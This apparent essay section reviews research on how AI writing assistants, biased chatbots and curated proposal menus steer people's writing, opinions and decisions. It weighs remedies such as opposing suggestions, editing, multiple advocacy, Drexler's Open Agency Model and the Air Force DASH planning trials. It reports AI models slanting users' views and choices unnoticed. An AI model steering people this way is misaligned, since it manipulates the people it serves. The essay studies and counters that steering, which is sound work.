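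In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) then examined which topics people wrote about in 1,291 of the sessions on social media. The odds that a writer covered a topic were 3.97 times as high if they had seen at least one suggestion on it, and 1.65 times as high when counting only text that people wrote themselves. Part of this link may arise because the assistant continues what the writer has just typed, so someone already writing about loneliness will get suggestions about loneliness. But the two assistants favoured different topics, and their users' posts differed in the same way. "Addiction and distraction" made up 18.6 percent of the critical assistant's suggestions and 14.5 percent of its users' text.

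In interviews with 19 other writers, one said they had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media but accepted critical suggestions because they "weren't wrong". Two others disagreed with their assistants and argued back, so even the suggestions they rejected influenced what they wrote about. Writers felt in control because they could reject or edit anything, but they had no control over which ideas they saw. The critical assistant raised addiction, bullying and loneliness, which are different topics but all are criticisms of social media.

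Longer suggestions may also influence people more. *When Stereotypes GTG* (2024), which tests single-word suggestions, cites earlier evidence that paragraphs sway people's opinions more. If so, the whole drafts that assistants now write could have more influence than the phrases used in most of these experiments.

A language model can slant what people write even if nobody designed it to. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) had language models draft social media posts from a given argument and improve posts that people had written, a service that LinkedIn already offers. The paper shows a model shifting posts towards "in favour", even though it used similar numbers of posts for and against each topic. Someone who asked only for better grammar could publish a slightly different view from the one they wrote.

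A slanted AI can also sway people in conversation. In *Biased AI can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2024), Democrats and Republicans discussed political questions with a liberal, conservative or neutral chatbot without knowing which they had. Those with a partisan chatbot moved towards its side, even when it opposed their own. The effect can continue after people stop using the AI. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, people who had sorted medical images with help from a biased system later made the same kind of error without it.

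### Whether opposing suggestions help

An obvious remedy is to show suggestions from both sides next to each other. Nobody in the experiment by Jakesch and colleagues had a balanced assistant, so we can't learn from it whether this works. A single polished completion can feel like the default, so Bhat and colleagues recommend in *Reactive Writers* that tools offer alternatives and show how each would change the surrounding text, though they did not test this.

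The closest test used search results. In *Suppressing the Search Engine Manipulation Effect (SEME)*, Epstein, Robertson and colleagues (2017) ran three experiments with 3,600 people in 39 countries, using election search results that favoured one candidate. Voting preferences shifted by 39.0 percent. A warning about the bias reduced the shift to 22.1 percent, and a more detailed warning to 13.8 percent. Only alternating between results for each candidate eliminated the shift.

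These percentages measure the relative increase in the number of people who held the favoured view. In *Can biased search results change people’s opinions about anything at all?*, a later experiment from the same line of research, a shift of 17.8 percent means that this number rose from 135 to 159. The few people who noticed the bias in that research shifted further than the rest, so noticing it didn't protect them.

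Alternation was almost certain to remove the average shift, because an even list favours neither candidate. Individual readers may still have changed their minds in both directions, for good or bad reasons. The result does show that the order of an even list didn't matter enough to shift people towards whichever candidate came first.

*Biased AI Improves Human Decision-Making But Reduces Trust* reports trials in which 2,500 participants evaluated information with an AI assistant. They did better with a politically biased assistant than with a neutral one, especially when the biased assistant disagreed with them. However, they trusted the biased assistants too little and the neutral ones too much. This gap between trust and performance closed when participants had two assistants with biases on either side of their own view.

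This is a reason to prefer two openly opposed proposals to one that sounds neutral. But these people were judging claims, not choosing what to write or do. Two opposed proposals can also leave out a third position. If the head of the clinic sees the best case for evening sessions and the best case against them, she may spend the whole afternoon weighing the two and not consider other options.

### Saying no, editing and going first

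A person who receives a menu has a few defences, and one is to reject every option. How well this protects her depends on what happens then. Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal showed this in 1978 for officials who put a spending proposal to voters.

Suppose the head wants two evening sessions a week, the clinic has none, and a supplier paid per session wants as many as possible. She dislikes one session too many as much as one too few. If she can only accept or reject, she will accept any plan with fewer than four sessions, because four is as far from two as zero is. The supplier can therefore get almost twice what she wants. If she can edit the plan, and editing bothers her as much as being half a session off, she will accept no more than two and a half sessions.

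A "none of these" button is therefore weak protection when doing nothing has bad consequences. Letting the person easily edit the proposals protects them much better. Menus of finished work are worrying for the same reason. A sentence is easy to rewrite, but a person who rejects a complete software system or a two-year plan may have nothing to put in its place.

The calculation assumes she knows she wants two sessions. Editing helps her get what she already wants, but it does little if the menu changes what she wants. People in the social media experiment could edit every word, and their posts and opinions still shifted.

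That is another reason for her to write her own plan first, as the experiment on advertising copy suggested. It may be enough to list the ways she wants the proposals to differ, such as cost, evening work for staff and what happens to patients without mobile phones, because she could then see which ones the menu leaves out. In *Reactive Writers*, suggestions often arrived before people had finished working out their own ideas, when a slant can influence them most.

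Going first might protect opinions too, though the evidence is indirect. Jakesch and colleagues chose not to ask people for their overall opinion before the writing task, because stating it might have committed them to it and interfered with measuring the assistant's influence. A person who wants to resist that influence could use this commitment by stating her opinion first. But she might also stick to a bad plan when the assistant shows her a better one. Going first also takes work, which people often use an assistant to avoid.

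### Independent proposers and critics

Governments have tried to solve the problem by giving the job of proposing to several people who disagree. The political scientist Alexander George made the case for this in *The Case for Multiple Advocacy in Making Foreign Policy* (1972). Under *multiple advocacy*, officials with different views argue for their options in front of the president, who then decides. George thought it would work only under three conditions:

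- The advocates have roughly comparable influence, information, staff and skill.
- The president takes part and keeps an eye on the process.
- There is enough time for a real debate.

George also wanted a custodian to keep the process fair, for example by strengthening a weak advocate or finding someone to argue for an unpopular option. The custodian should not also be an advocate, since he could then tilt the debate he is supposed to manage. For an AI menu, this suggests that the company that composes the menu shouldn't also sell one of the options on it. George based his argument on past foreign policy decisions, where it is hard to know what another process would have produced.

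The engineer Eric Drexler proposed a similar division of labour for AI in *The Open Agency Model* (2023). Some models generate a range of plans, others criticise them, people choose, and further systems carry out the limited tasks that the chosen plan requires. No single system controls both which plans a person sees and what the person learns about them. Drexler intends the design to reduce the risks of very capable AI, but he doesn't report a test of it.

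How much the division helps depends on how independent the proposers are. If three assistants each have a 40 percent chance of leaving out the plan that the head needs, and they do so independently, all three will leave it out only 6 percent of the time. If they are copies of one model, the figure stays at 40 percent. Models from different companies fall in between, since their answers to open questions were almost as alike as answers from the same model. Using models from several companies should reduce a commercial slant, because rival suppliers want to sell different things, but it will do less to reduce a slant that all the models learned from similar training data.

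A critic that only looks for errors in each plan won't notice when a good plan is missing from the menu. A designer could instead give the critic the head's request along with the menu, and ask for the best plan that the menu lacks. It may also matter whether the disagreement is real. In an experiment by Charlan Nemeth, Keith Brown and John Rogers (2001), groups came up with more original ideas when one member truly disagreed than when a member played devil's advocate. A language model told to object may be more like the devil's advocate, though the experiment tested only people.

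### Courses of action that must differ

When a staff prepares several plans, or *courses of action*, for a commander, US Army doctrine requires each one to be feasible, acceptable, suitable, complete and *distinguishable*. A plan is distinguishable if it differs significantly from the others, for instance in where the main attack falls or how the commander uses the reserve.

The five tests rule out much of what a staff might try in order to steer the commander's choice. "Distinguishable" excludes near-duplicates, and "feasible" and "acceptable" exclude most straw options. But the staff applies the tests only to existing plans, so they can't detect a missing one. A staff that wants the commander to attack from the north can pass all five tests with attacks from the north-west, north and north-east, if it persuades itself that the differences are significant.

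In 2025 the US Air Force tested AI tools for drafting such plans in a series of experiments called DASH. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) reports a general's account of the second experiment, and Henley, in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, gives the Air Force's own figures for the third:

| | Human staff | AI tools |
|---|---|---|
| Second experiment: plans and time | 3 in about 16 minutes | 10 in about 8 seconds |
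| Third experiment: time | About 19 minutes | Under a minute |
| Third experiment: share judged viable | 48% | 97% (best system) |

In the second experiment, the AI tools were about 400 times as fast per plan, but not all of their plans would have worked. According to the general, Robert Claude, the mistakes were subtle, such as failing to allow for the right sensor in certain weather. A commander with ten plans and little time could easily miss such a mistake. The U.S. Department of War said the software's accuracy was on par with human performance. Both accounts can be true, because human staff evidently make many unworkable plans too.

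The gap between 97 and 48 percent in the third experiment is less impressive than it looks, because seven teams took part and the 97 percent is for the best system, while the 48 percent describes typical human performance. The simulation also didn't fully include weather. Organisers added its effects by hand, for instance by announcing that an airfield had closed, so the experiment may have been a poor test of the mistakes Claude described. Even so, a gap that wide suggests the best tool could at least produce workable first drafts. One participant, First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, called some of the results "about 80% solutions" and a good foundation to build on.

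These figures don't measure whether the plans were meaningfully different. Colonel John Ohlund, who led the team behind the experiments, gave the example of a bomber that can approach its target from several directions, each with different risks and support needs. Those would be real alternatives for a commander, but ten routes from the same direction, a few miles apart, would count just as much towards the totals.

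AI tools already produce far more proposals than anyone can read. In the second experiment, according to the U.S. Department of War, two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. A program or an officer has to reduce those to a few before a commander sees them. Picking three out of 300 takes about 22 bits of selection, almost five more than picking three out of 100, while the commander's choice among the three is 1.6 bits in either case.
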